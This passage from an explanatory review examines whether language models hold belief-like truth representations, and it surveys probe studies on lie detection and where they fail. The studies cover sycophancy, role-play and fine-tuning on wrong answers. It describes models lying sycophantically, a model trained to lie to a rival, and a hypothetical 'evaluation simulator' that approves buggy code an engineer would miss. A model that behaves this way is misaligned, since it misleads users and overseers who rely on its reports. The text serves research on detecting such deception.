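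Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chatbot, also changed how the directions relate to one another. Before post-training, probes trained on four of the types of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B Llama models. In the chatbot versions, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between the directions could help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic, though whatever makes chatbots more sycophantic could also cause the separation.

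### Other things a probe may detect

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily researchers can misread a failed probe. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B to play a game in which it sees a secret value, tells an ally the truth and lies to a rival. With an ally, the true value is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations might be tracking either. On conversations with rivals, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006, as if the model had replaced the truth with the lie. But a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The activations still contained the true value, although the probe may have found only a copy of it from the prompt.

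A probe trained only on code that the engineer judged accurately has the same problem. It may detect whether the engineer would approve the code, and so miss the dishonesty that developers hoped it would catch.

Fine-tuning can also mislead researchers. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five small models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes could tell the two copies' activations apart almost perfectly, and for four of the models, the probes did about as well on a second set of questions.

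This may not be a general sign of dishonesty, because probes could also distinguish copies trained on two random sets of data unrelated to honesty. The two distinctions used mostly different directions, so a difference in training data alone probably doesn't explain the whole result. More seriously, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions. Pushing the activations along the supposed honesty direction was also inconclusive, partly because it often made the models repeat themselves instead of answering. So although the study is good evidence that training on wrong answers leaves a trace, it is weak evidence that the trace represents truth.

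Probes can also fail when models role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at distinguishing true from false answers given by the same character.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

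After raising their early doubts, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means the state is mostly right about things the model should know. Truth directions do well on this, at least for simple facts. Coherence means the state stays consistent when researchers negate, combine or reword statements. The middle layers of some models handle negation well, but Zolfaghari's probes failed badly on reworded statements.

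Uniformity means that the same state, read in the same way, represents truth across subjects. The best evidence that models have it is the transfer between five types of truth, while the failures on counting and sycophancy are evidence against it. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that better methods could reveal more uniformity than simple linear probes can.

Use means that the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to write. In one example, a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. Researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state.

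The evidence that models use their representations of truth is the weakest. Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model labelled statements true or false, but labelling them was the model's only task. Ying and colleagues got much smaller effects when the model had to answer questions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly distinguished questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but pushing along it made the model fabricate more. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), pushing along a factuality direction had opposite effects on answers about chakras, depending on whether the model had just had a long conversation about them.

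Even a state that met all four conditions might not follow the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein chose accuracy over reasonableness because it is easier to test and better explains a model's success. They also left open how a model's beliefs should change over time. The weather model could therefore have a belief-like state about sunshine that meets all four conditions but changes too much after a warm reading.

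### What the findings give each view

The transfer between types of truth gives some support to defenders of the guarantee. If training builds a mechanism that regulates claims about temperature for truth, a shared truth direction could let the same mechanism regulate claims about sunshine. But the guarantee also requires that direction to influence the model's answers on every subject, and experiments so far give little evidence that it does.

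A model can also represent truth without having it as a goal. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how predicting text could produce a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so a model that can tell true from false predicts the next words better. In the paper's small artificial model, the model memorised facts first and developed a truth direction only later. Instrumentalists would expect this, since tracking truth improved the model's score.

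A model could have a perfectly general truth direction and still have a misgeneralised goal, since an evaluation simulator can recognise the bugs it approves. The narrow truth directions, and the changes that post-training makes, fit better with the view that models have no single goal of truth.

On that view, a model may follow the evidence because it plays a careful character, so it matters whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used probes to score false claims that people of the time believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. A score of 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores by only 0.05, although the model almost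 always stayed in character. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12.

A light role therefore seems to change what a model says much more than what it represents as true. If so, the weather model could play a boastful forecaster and still represent sunshine as only slightly more likely than not. Deeper character training might also change what the model represents as true.

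### Testing whether a truth representation guides answers

Researchers could test this on the weather model by training a probe only on claims about temperature, rainfall and wind, then applying it to "the sun was shining". If the model has a general truth representation that follows the evidence, the probe's score should rise after a warm reading, but not if the model is also told in the prompt that the thermometer is jammed.

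They could then push the model's activations along the probe's direction without changing the prompt. If the representation guides the model's behaviour, the model should become more confident of sunshine and more willing to recommend sunscreen. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing this with equally large pushes in random directions and checking that the results hold when the wording changes.

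Success would still not show that truth is the model's goal, because a model that lies would also need to represent what is true. Researchers could test the goal more directly with the code-checking model by choosing code with a bug that the engineer would miss, then changing the model's internal representation of "this code is correct" from false to true. An honest model should change its answer from "incorrect" to "correct". An evaluation simulator would already have answered "correct", so the change should not affect its answer.
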